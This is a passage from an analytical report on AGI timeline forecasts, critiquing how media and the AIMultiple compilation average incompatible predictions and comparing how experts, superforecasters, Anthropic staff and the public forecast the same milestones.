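Two weeks later, the news site Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), whose full headline adds that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The line below it reads "AI is speeding up research, potentially creating a runaway loop." Together they present faster research as a cause and superintelligence as a separate, possible result, but they give a date only for superintelligence. The headline omits the automated researcher, the milestone that Lifland and colleagues thought likely in 2027. Their 35 to 65% was for AI that matches top experts,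 which by their definitions falls short of superintelligence. "May" and "as soon as" are fair words for odds like these, though a reader could easily mistake an early possibility for the expected date.

Specialists used "superintelligence" just as loosely. Mowshowitz applied it to both SAR and TED-AI. Tadepalli summarized the group's forecast as superintelligence in 2027, although the group's probability for TED-AI ranges from about one in three to about two in three.

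The authors' title for their update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, didn't help. It goes further than the claim that SAR will probably arrive that year, because an intelligence explosion, in their model, is the rapid self-improvement that follows once AI has taken over AI research. "After all" also suggests that they had once firmly predicted 2027 and then withdrawn the prediction, which is the impression they had tried to correct in January.

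## Analyses that average thousands of AGI predictions

Some writers deal with conflicting dates by averaging as many as they can find. The best-known collection comes from the technology research firm AIMultiple, which first published it in 2017 and updates it often. It covered about 1,700 people in 2024, 8,590 predictions in May 2025 and 10,000 in November 2026. In *AGI/Singularity* (2026), the firm's principal analyst, Cem Dilmegani, now puts the arrival of AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s.

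Of the 8,590 predictions in the 2025 version, 38% came from Metaculus users, and most of the others came from survey participants who had answered differently worded questions about different events. News sites have presented such totals as the combined judgment of thousands of experts. ZME Science, for example, described the 2025 version as a "sweeping analysis" of predictions from 8,590 scientists, entrepreneurs and AI researchers.

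### What AIMultiple counts as one prediction

The total in Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* (2025) is the sum of 5,288 survey participants, 3,290 participants in Metaculus questions and 12 well-known people, each counted equally.

The Metaculus figure adds up the participants in four questions, so a user who answered all four counts as four predictions. One of the questions asked users to predict what date top forecasters would give for AGI as of July 2022. Dilmegani also attached the wrong year to some answers. He listed 2030 as the date that 1,474 people gave for general AI "in 2020", but 2030 was the median in early 2025, and the 2020 median was about 2070.

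Dilmegani counts survey participants even if they never gave the date he reports. The three AI Impacts surveys together had 3,868 participants but only about 2,430 usable answers about HLMI (machines that can do every task), the milestone he uses. About 1,070 other people answered about full automation of labor instead, and he leaves out their much later dates. The 2025 list of surveys also included one of 475 people that, as Dilmegani acknowledged, had not asked when AGI would arrive.

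The well-known people include Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, who is listed with a date of 2040. A reader named Isaac pointed out in 2021 that Winston had been joking. In the original passage, Winston said that people had been predicting human-level AI in 20 years for the past 50, and added, "with a knife at my throat, I would say 20 years". Dilmegani replied that he should have read the source more carefully, and he reworded the entry, but 2040 is still on the list five years later.

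The predictions also concern very different milestones. These are some of the ones in the November 2026 version, with the dates as Dilmegani gives them:

| Source | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Baobao Zhang's survey, 2019 | Machines beat the median worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
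| Ross Gruetzemacher's survey, 2018 | AI does 99% of paid tasks at least as well as an average person | 2068 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Half of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 |
| Metaculus | One system passes four fairly easy tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus | AI passes a long, adversarial Turing test | 2029 |
| Kalshi, a prediction market | OpenAI achieves AGI | 45% by 2030 |
| Polymarket, a prediction market | OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI | 9% before 2027 |
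| Jensen Huang, 2024 | AI matches or beats people on any test | 2029 |
| Sam Altman, 2026 | OpenAI has an internal system that he would call AGI | End of 2026 |

Dilmegani defines AGI as AI that matches human cognitive abilities across all tasks, and uses "singularity" for the same event. But elsewhere he says a singularity also requires superhuman speed and near-perfect memory, and should result in machine consciousness. Nothing in the table requires consciousness. In 2024 a reader asked whether he was calling the arrival of AGI the singularity, but got no reply.

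### Three headline answers in under three years

The table compares the three versions. The last column gives the range in which, according to Dilmegani, most surveys reach a 50% chance.

| Version | Predictions or people | Headline answer | Survey medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 1,700 | Before the end of the century | No range given |
| May 2025 | 8,590 | Around 2040 for researchers, around 2030 for entrepreneurs | 2040 to 2061 |
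| November 2026 | 10,000 | Late 2020s to early 2030s | 2047 to 2061 |

AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* (2024) stated that a majority of participants in every survey expected the singularity before 2060, but it listed a 2019 survey in which 45% did.

Anyone who read the headline answer in May 2025 as "researchers say 2040" would have seen it move about ten years earlier by November 2026. Over the same period, the survey dates on Dilmegani's list became later. He had given 2040 as the result of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and has since corrected it to 2047. (One of that survey's two question forms did produce a median of 2040, but he doesn't explain where his figure came from.) He also added the LEAP median of 2050. No survey on his list has a median before 2040, so the new headline can't come from those surveys.

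It doesn't come from a change on Metaculus either. Dilmegani's dates for the two general AI questions are two and three years later than in the 2025 version. The later date, given as 2033 as of August 2026, seems to be out of date, since the Metaculus median had moved to November 2030 by late July.

Only the well-known people's dates moved earlier. If each range counts as its midpoint, the median of the 12 dates in the 2025 list is between 2033 and 2034, and the median of the 14 dates in the 2026 version is 2029. Altman and Demis Hassabis account for almost the whole shift, since updating only their dates in the old list moves its median to between 2029 and 2030.

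Altman's date moved from 2035 to 2026, but the first date was for superintelligence and the second is for a system inside OpenAI that meets the company's definition of AGI. Hassabis's moved from 2035, the far end of his earlier range, to 2028 or 2029. In October 2026, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AI to match the human brain within two to three years. The new date is only one or two years earlier than the one he gave in January.

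The headline changed partly because a few new forecasts came in, but more because of which forecasts Dilmegani selected. In 2025, he reported separate answers for researchers and entrepreneurs. In 2026, he gives one answer that fits the forecasting platforms and the entrepreneurs but excludes every survey of researchers, although surveys supply about 6,000 of the 10,000 predictions.

Dilmegani dates a forecast by Samotsvety, a team of eight experienced forecasters, to January 2026, but its figures appear to be from January 2023. The forecast gives AGI a 50% chance by 2041.

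### A range of medians in the news

Live Science covered an 18 February update that counted about 8,600 predictions in *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*. The date in the headline comes from Dario Amodei, who had originally given it as the earliest he considered plausible. According to the text below the headline, scientists "generally say it will come before 2040".

The story also describes an "averaging of the data" that gives a 50% chance of human-level AI at some point between 2040 and 2061. But Dilmegani had written that most of the surveys reach a 50% chance in a year between 2040 and 2061. That is a range of medians from separate surveys, which he had not averaged.

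The two statements imply very different odds. The 2023 survey's curve reaches about 40% by 2040 and about 60% by 2060, which leaves only about a 20% chance that AGI arrives between those years and about a 40% chance that it arrives after 2060 or never. A reader of Live Science would think AGI had at least an even chance of arriving in a particular 21-year window.

Live Science also reported that the 2023 survey "suggested AGI will be achieved by 2040 at the latest". The reporter copied the year from Dilmegani, who had it wrong at the time, but added "at the latest", which presents a date with a 50% probability as a deadline. ZME Science copied the wrong year too, but kept the 50% probability.

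The magazine *Popular Mechanics* went further, with headlines that put the singularity six months away and later three months away, based on one executive's date. The shorter countdown didn't require a new forecast, since the time left until a fixed date shrinks every month.

### Averages of different events

The three headline dates are 2027 for automated AI research, 2030 for Metaculus's general AI and 2047 for HLMI. Their mean is about 2035, but if all three forecasts were exactly right, none of these events would happen that year.

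The mean also depends on which milestones the compiler includes. Adding Metaculus's easier question, which has a median of 2027, would lower the mean to about 2033.

AIMultiple's chart has a milder form of this problem. For each year, Dilmegani plots a weighted average of the predictions within each of three categories: surveys, platforms and individuals. Separating the categories is sensible, but each one still mixes milestones. For example, his three current Metaculus dates of 2028, 2029 and 2033 are for different tests. He doesn't describe the weights, but if they are numbers of participants, these dates average to about the middle of 2030, which isn't the forecast for any of the tests.

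In May 2026 a reader named Ellis asked why scientists had become more pessimistic between 2012, when the chart showed them expecting AGI in 2045, and 2018, when it showed them expecting it in 2068. Sıla Ermut, who researched the article with Dilmegani, suggested that scientists had seen several more years of progress and had come to appreciate how difficult general intelligence was.

But the two points come from different surveys. The first is presumably the midpoint of the 2040 to 2050 range that Dilmegani reports for a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The second is the median from Gruetzemacher's survey, which had different respondents and used a very demanding milestone, 99% of all tasks people are paid to do. The chart is therefore not evidence that scientists became more cautious in those years, though they may have.

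### Two forecasters and one event

Averaging can go wrong even when everyone forecasts the same event. In an invented example, forecaster A gives a 50% chance by 2030 and 100% by 2040, while forecaster B gives no chance before 2060, 50% by 2070 and 100% by 2080.

Their medians are 2030 and 2070, which average 2050. Pooling their probabilities means averaging the chances they give for each year:

| By the year | A | B | Pooled chance |
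|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 2040 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2050 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2060 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2070 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2080 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A is certain that the event will have happened by 2040, and B is certain it won't happen before 2060. Their pooled chance reaches 50% in 2040 and stays there until 2060. The average of their medians is therefore a year in which both rule out the event.

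The pooled curve has no single convincing median either. The median is usually taken as the first year in which the chance reaches 50%, which here is 2040. But if A's forecast had a weight of 49% instead of 50%, the pooled chance would stay at 49% until 2060, and the median would be about 20 years later. The sensible summary of these two forecasts is that the event will happen either by 2040 or after 2060.

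A linear pool averages the probabilities forecasters give for each date, while quantile averaging averages the dates they give for each probability, such as their 10% years or their 50% years. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that both methods give the same mean date, but quantile averaging tends to give a narrower, more confident forecast.

The difference comes from how each method treats disagreement. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* gives the formula for the variance of a linear pool, where *wᵢ* is the weight of forecast *i*, *μᵢ* and *σᵢ*² are its mean and variance, and *μ* is the mean of the pool:

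*σ*² = Σ *wᵢσᵢ*² + Σ *wᵢ*(*μᵢ* − *μ*)²

The first term is the forecasters' own uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. Suppose A and B each have a standard deviation of 6 years and their means are 40 years apart, so each is 20 years from the middle. The pooled variance is 36 + 400 = 436, and the standard deviation is about 21 years. If the two curves have the same shape, quantile averaging leaves the standard deviation at 6 years, so the combined forecast is as narrow as each individual forecast even though A and B disagree by decades.

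Quantile averaging is sometimes reasonable. If every forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, a linear pool will be too wide. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) describes this concern, along with the concern that quantile averages can be too narrow when the individual forecasts are. The paper proposes a compromise between the two methods.

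Forecasters usually choose a method by checking which one did better in the past, but nobody can do that for AGI dates. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a paper on predicting epidemics, suggests choosing by what the disagreement between forecasts means. A linear pool preserves disagreement as meaningful, while quantile averaging treats it as something like sampling error. If two laboratories measure the same quantity with imperfect instruments, their results differ because of error, so averaging them makes sense. Pooling the probabilities is the better choice for A and B, because they have incompatible beliefs about how AI will develop, and for most real forecasters of AGI. AI Impacts pools forecasts this way.

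Dilmegani couldn't easily do the same because many of his sources provide only a single year, with no curve, and others, such as the market prices, provide only a single probability.

### When more forecasts help

The usual defense of large compilations is that crowds are wiser than individuals, and there is good evidence for this. *Forecasting: theory and practice*, a broad review cited here as *Forecasting* (2020), explains that averaging helps when estimates "bracket" the truth, with some too high and others too low. Suppose an event will happen in 2035 and two people predict 2030 and 2045. They are wrong by 5 and 10 years, or 7.5 on average, but the mean of their predictions is wrong by only 2.5. If they predict 2045 and 2055 instead, their average error is 15 years, the same as the error of the mean. Averaging therefore does at least as well as the average forecaster, and sometimes much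 better.

This argument holds only if everyone is estimating the same quantity. Dates for different milestones can't bracket the true date, because they don't share one.

Even for one event, the size of the crowd matters less than its independence. In a large crowd, *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* expects averaging to help a great deal when people's judgments are independent and very little when they are heavily correlated. If each person's error has a standard deviation *s* and any two people's errors have a correlation *r*, the error of the average of *n* predictions has a standard deviation of

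*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If individual predictions are typically off by 20 years and their errors are uncorrelated, an average of 10 predictions would typically be off by about 6 years, and an average of 10,000 by about 0.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the averages would typically be off by about 14.8 and 14.1 years, so the extra 9,990 predictions reduce the error by about eight months.

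Predictions of AGI are surely correlated, because forecasters see the same new models, read the same arguments and look up each other's dates. Some of AIMultiple's 10,000 predictions also come from the same people. The participant counts for the three current Metaculus questions add up to 3,880, which is nearly all of the 3,900 predictions that Dilmegani attributes to Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi together. Many users have probably answered more than one of the three questions.

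### A chart that follows individuals

A chart by the forecasting company FutureSearch avoids most of these problems by not averaging forecasts. It shows how individuals' AGI forecasts changed between 2023 and 2026, and includes only people who had made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty. Each line follows one person, as in a panel survey, so newcomers can't shift it.

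The chart uses a single definition of AGI, under which most purely cognitive labor can be automated with better quality, speed and cost than people offer. FutureSearch admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters. The chart's author also warned that people sometimes change their definition between forecasts, that he had rounded the forecasts to four dates, and that he had partly guessed the 80% intervals because people report uncertainty in different ways.

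These caveats help readers know what to check, but they don't remove the problems. A change of milestone can still look like a change of mind, and the chart can't represent AI researchers in general because the author chose the forecasters himself, mostly for their track records. Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier during 2023 and 2024, and several moved them later during 2025. Everyone who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. AIMultiple's averages can't show whether individuals changed their minds, because the averages also change whenever Dilmegani adds or corrects a source.

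## How much forecasters disagree when the question is the same

Conflicting AGI dates often refer to different events, so forecasters might seem to disagree only about definitions. Asking several groups the same question tests this, because any remaining disagreement can't come from the choice of milestone. Researchers have run several such comparisons since 2025. The groups nearly agree in some and are 52 percentage points apart in one.

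### Eight-hour software tasks

The simplest comparison comes from the spring 2026 wave of LEAP, the survey in which experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. METR's benchmark measures this, so forecasters don't have to interpret the word "general" or guess how a panel will vote. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

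Definitions can't explain the nine years between the superforecasters and the public. But the experts and the superforecasters are only two years apart.

Panelists also forecast the longest task a model would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. All three groups therefore expected the record to at least double in about eight months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes slightly more than one further doubling, but the median forecasts imply that this would take at least three years according to experts, one to two years according to superforecasters and at least ten according to the public. Medians from separate questions can't be compared exactly, but the groups seem to have agreed about the rest of 2026 and disagreed about how soon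 progress would slow down. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress experts expected in 2026 had already happened by May.

### Five groups and three scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the paper, which several members of the Forecasting Research Institute co-wrote. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

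Respondents gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, to slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. The scenarios resemble those in LEAP's first wave. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

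The table shows the middle half of the answers in each group. Karger and colleagues combine AI company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts" in most of their results.

| Group | People | Chance of slow progress | Chance of rapid progress | Yearly economic growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 17 to 60% | 7 to 20% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 27 company employees, 25 policy researchers | 17 to 60% | 5 to 20% | 5.3% |
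| Superforecasters | 38 | 30 to 66% | 5 to 15% | 4.0% |
| US public | 401 | 20 to 60% | 5 to 25% | 4.5% |

Average forecasts differ much less between groups than individual forecasts do within them. The average chance given to slow progress was 39% among economists, 41% among the public and 45% among superforecasters, a spread of six points. Among the economists alone, the middle half of the answers spans 43 points. Knowing someone's profession therefore doesn't help much in predicting which scenario they expect.

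The scenario question shares two weaknesses with LEAP's version. Respondents had to say which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, and they could not choose less progress than "slow". Combining the AI experts' answers also hides any difference between company employees and policy researchers, though a separate result for 27 employees would have been unreliable.

All the groups expected the economy to grow by 2.4 or 2.5% a year up to 2030, but they diverged more when Karger and colleagues told them to assume rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues calculated that most of the variation in the economists' forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The calculation assumes that the economists pictured roughly the same AI when they read each scenario. Cunningham, another researcher, had argued the opposite, that people agree about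 the economics and differ over how fast AI will improve.

When the milestone for AGI is an economic effect, the forecast date also depends on how quickly the forecaster expects businesses to adopt AI. Two economists could expect the same AI systems in the same year and agree on what "transforming the economy" means, but still date the transformation decades apart because one expects businesses to adopt AI as slowly as they adopted electricity.

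### Anthropic's staff and the US public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Of those who answered, 91% of the staff and 39% of the US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

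These percentages are shares of people, so 91% doesn't mean that staff saw a 91% chance. If every employee thought such a discovery 60% likely and every other adult thought it 40% likely, their beliefs would be only 20 points apart. But if people say yes to whatever they consider more likely than not, all of the staff and none of the public would say yes. The two groups' probabilities could differ by more or less than 52 points.

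The two polls also differed in method. 박정환's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), explains that the public could answer "don't know", but the staff could only skip a question. Between 12 and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and Anthropic left those answers out. Even if all of them had said yes, the 39% would have risen only to between 46 and 52%. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, and Anthropic weighted their answers to match the population. When the polling company repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Even these higher figures are far below the staff's.

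The answers to another question are less comparable. On average, Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while employed US adults expected 28%. The wording was the same, but "your work" means programming or research for many Anthropic staff, and nursing, driving or selling for many other respondents. Part of the gap could therefore exist even if everyone held the same view of AI.

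Sacher and colleagues also asked about unemployment. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the two groups reason similarly about the labor market but disagree about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues did not find this pattern among economists. Both results can be right, since a company and the general public may differ mainly over capabilities while economists differ mainly over economics.

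The answers also depended on whether people forecast the economy directly. Anthropic put each person's answers about AI's abilities, adoption and time savings into an economic model, which gave growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the median US adult and 17.1% for the median employee. Karger and colleagues had asked a public sample directly about growth over the five years to 2030, and the median answer was 2.4% a year. The surveys differ in sample, month and forecast period, and the 5.4% depends on Anthropic's model. Still, the public's beliefs about AI seem to imply more economic change than people forecast when asked directly.

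### Forecasts that have come due

If the groups really disagree, their past forecasts might show which to trust. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He checked the figures in an article he wrote in March 2025, his own answers as a LEAP panelist, and the forecasts of the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He also considered company leaders' public statements and the *AI 2027* scenario.

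Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He had forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and most panelists had forecast lower scores. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

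Mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. In 2025, as Murphy and colleagues report, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the list. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. (The December 2024 survey was a new wave of ESPAI. AI Impacts has now published its results, so the October 2023 answers behind the 2047 date are no longer the latest in the series.)

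The main exception was company leaders, whom Todd judged slightly too optimistic because things they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. LEAP has no separate group of company leaders, so he graded them on public statements about other matters. Their score therefore depends on which statements are included. Musk's prediction that AI would surpass any single person in 2025 would lower it, while Eric Schmidt's July 2025 prediction about mathematics, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy", would raise it.

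The many misses are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly all of these questions depend on how fast AI improved in 2025 and 2026. Todd says his early forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and it did. Anyone who made that mistake would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and revenue, so a dozen misses may be little more evidence than one. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

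An older tournament shows a similar pattern over three years. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades 169 people's 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress on the AI questions, and that superforecasters did so more. In the same tournament, superforecasters had given a median date of 2060 for advanced AI and experts 2046, so the superforecasters' later date should be discounted somewhat. Superforecasters don't always give later dates, though. In 2026 they expected eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than LEAP's experts did.

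### A group that was right about benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey with better results. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts from 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of that year. The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
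| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

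These forecasters expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than most LEAP panelists, answering months later, expected for the end of 2026. They were also unusually likely to expect AGI soon, and half of them thought HLMI (machines that can do every task) would arrive by 2030.

To test whether people who expect AGI soon understand AI better, Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Forecasters with earlier dates tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate overall. Those with later dates did very slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

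### From a benchmark score to an AGI date

Benchmark scores can't settle an argument about when AGI will arrive if both sides expected the same scores. Someone undecided between AGI by 2030 and AGI after 2045 should remain just as undecided after seeing a FrontierMath score of 40% if both views made that score equally likely.

Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who disagree about when AGI will arrive. Erdil thinks it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. RE-Bench, for instance, has well-defined problems with quick feedback, while a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and several strands of work at once. A model could therefore beat the human baseline on RE-Bench and still be unable to run the project.

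METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to study this kind of disagreement directly. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how fast progress would be and how society would change under certain hypothetical conditions. Answers to such questions differ only because people interpret the same evidence differently. The survey was a pilot, and 18 people are too few for a firm comparison between the groups.

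Underestimating AI's progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that a forecaster's AGI date is too late, either. A researcher who expected a Millennium problem to last until 2054 has learned that AI is much better at mathematics than they thought. They might bring their AGI date forward by many years, or they might hardly change it because they decide that proving theorems, where a computer can check each step, was always going to be easier for AI than managing a hospital ward.

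Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than test scores, because customers pay for the work models do. The AI Digest forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, although they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else did. That counts against the idea that models improve on tests without becoming more useful. But $30 billion in revenue is a tiny share of the world economy, and a firm can earn that much from an excellent programming tool that falls far short of LEAP's definition of AGI.

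Todd's rule for company leaders also becomes much less informative over longer periods. In January 2025, news outlets reported that Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything in two to three years. Multiplying that time by the same factor of one to three gives a date between 2027 and 2034.

### Who ends up in each group

The AI Digest survey used ESPAI's definition of HLMI word for word, so comparing the two is a useful check on how much it matters who answers. Half of the AI Digest forecasters expected HLMI by 2030. Among the researchers in the October 2023 ESPAI who named a year for a 50% chance, the median answer was 2043, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. The dates are 13 to 17 years apart under the same definition, which is about the same as the gap between Metaculus's 2030 and ESPAI's 2047.

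Some of that gap is due to timing. More than a year passed between the two surveys, and the ESPAI median had moved by 13 years in a similar period. But recruitment probably explains a good deal of it. AI Digest found most of its forecasters through X and its own newsletter, whose readers already follow AI closely. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Although 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, most of those had five years or less.

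Willingness to take part also affects who answers a long paid survey. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. The researchers adjusted for experience and region but couldn't adjust for interest in AI. They didn't reweight the smaller groups, so the answers of the 27 company employees can't be taken to represent their industry. Superforecasters qualified by predicting mostly geopolitical events, and 38 of the 54 invited took part, so interest in AI had less influence on who answered.

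It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's staff expect powerful AI soon because of what they see at work, which few other people have seen, or because people who already expected it chose to join. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

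Staff largely didn't rate today's AI well above the public's estimate, which suggests that their higher expectations don't come from knowing of secret abilities. They may instead expect more because they have watched AI take over their own tasks and assume the pace will continue. Polling new employees before their first day and again a year later would help separate what they believed when they applied from what they learned at work.

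### Separating definition from belief

LEAP gives the most direct comparison of how much forecasts depend on the milestone and how much they depend on who is forecasting, because the institute asked experts and superforecasters both questions in the same survey.

| Group | Eight-hour software tasks | AGI, assuming the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 2050 | 20 years |
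| Superforecasters | 2028 | 2047 | 19 years |

Changing the milestone moves the date by about 20 years, while changing the group moves it by two or three, so definitions could explain the whole gap between headline dates of 2027 and 2047. But the HLMI dates were up to 17 years apart even though the milestone stayed the same, so disagreement alone can also produce a gap as large as those in the news.

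We therefore can't attribute a fixed share of the disagreement to definitions, because how much a definition matters depends on what the forecaster believes. LEAP's experts expect two decades to pass between AI that can do long programming tasks and AI that can do every desk job. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks to arrive soon after AI that can replace a company's researchers, so a change of milestone barely moves their dates. Even if both groups used the same definition, they would still disagree about how hard the last steps are.

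The evidence is thinnest for the executives. Murphy and colleagues write that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders have said about imminent superintelligence, but the leaders of the big AI companies do not appear to have published answers to LEAP's AGI question or ESPAI's. The nearest substitute is the Anthropic poll. Its results make a real difference in belief very likely, but they can't be used to estimate how many years before LEAP's 2050 the staff would put the same milestone, because the poll asked a yes-or-no question about a scientific discovery.
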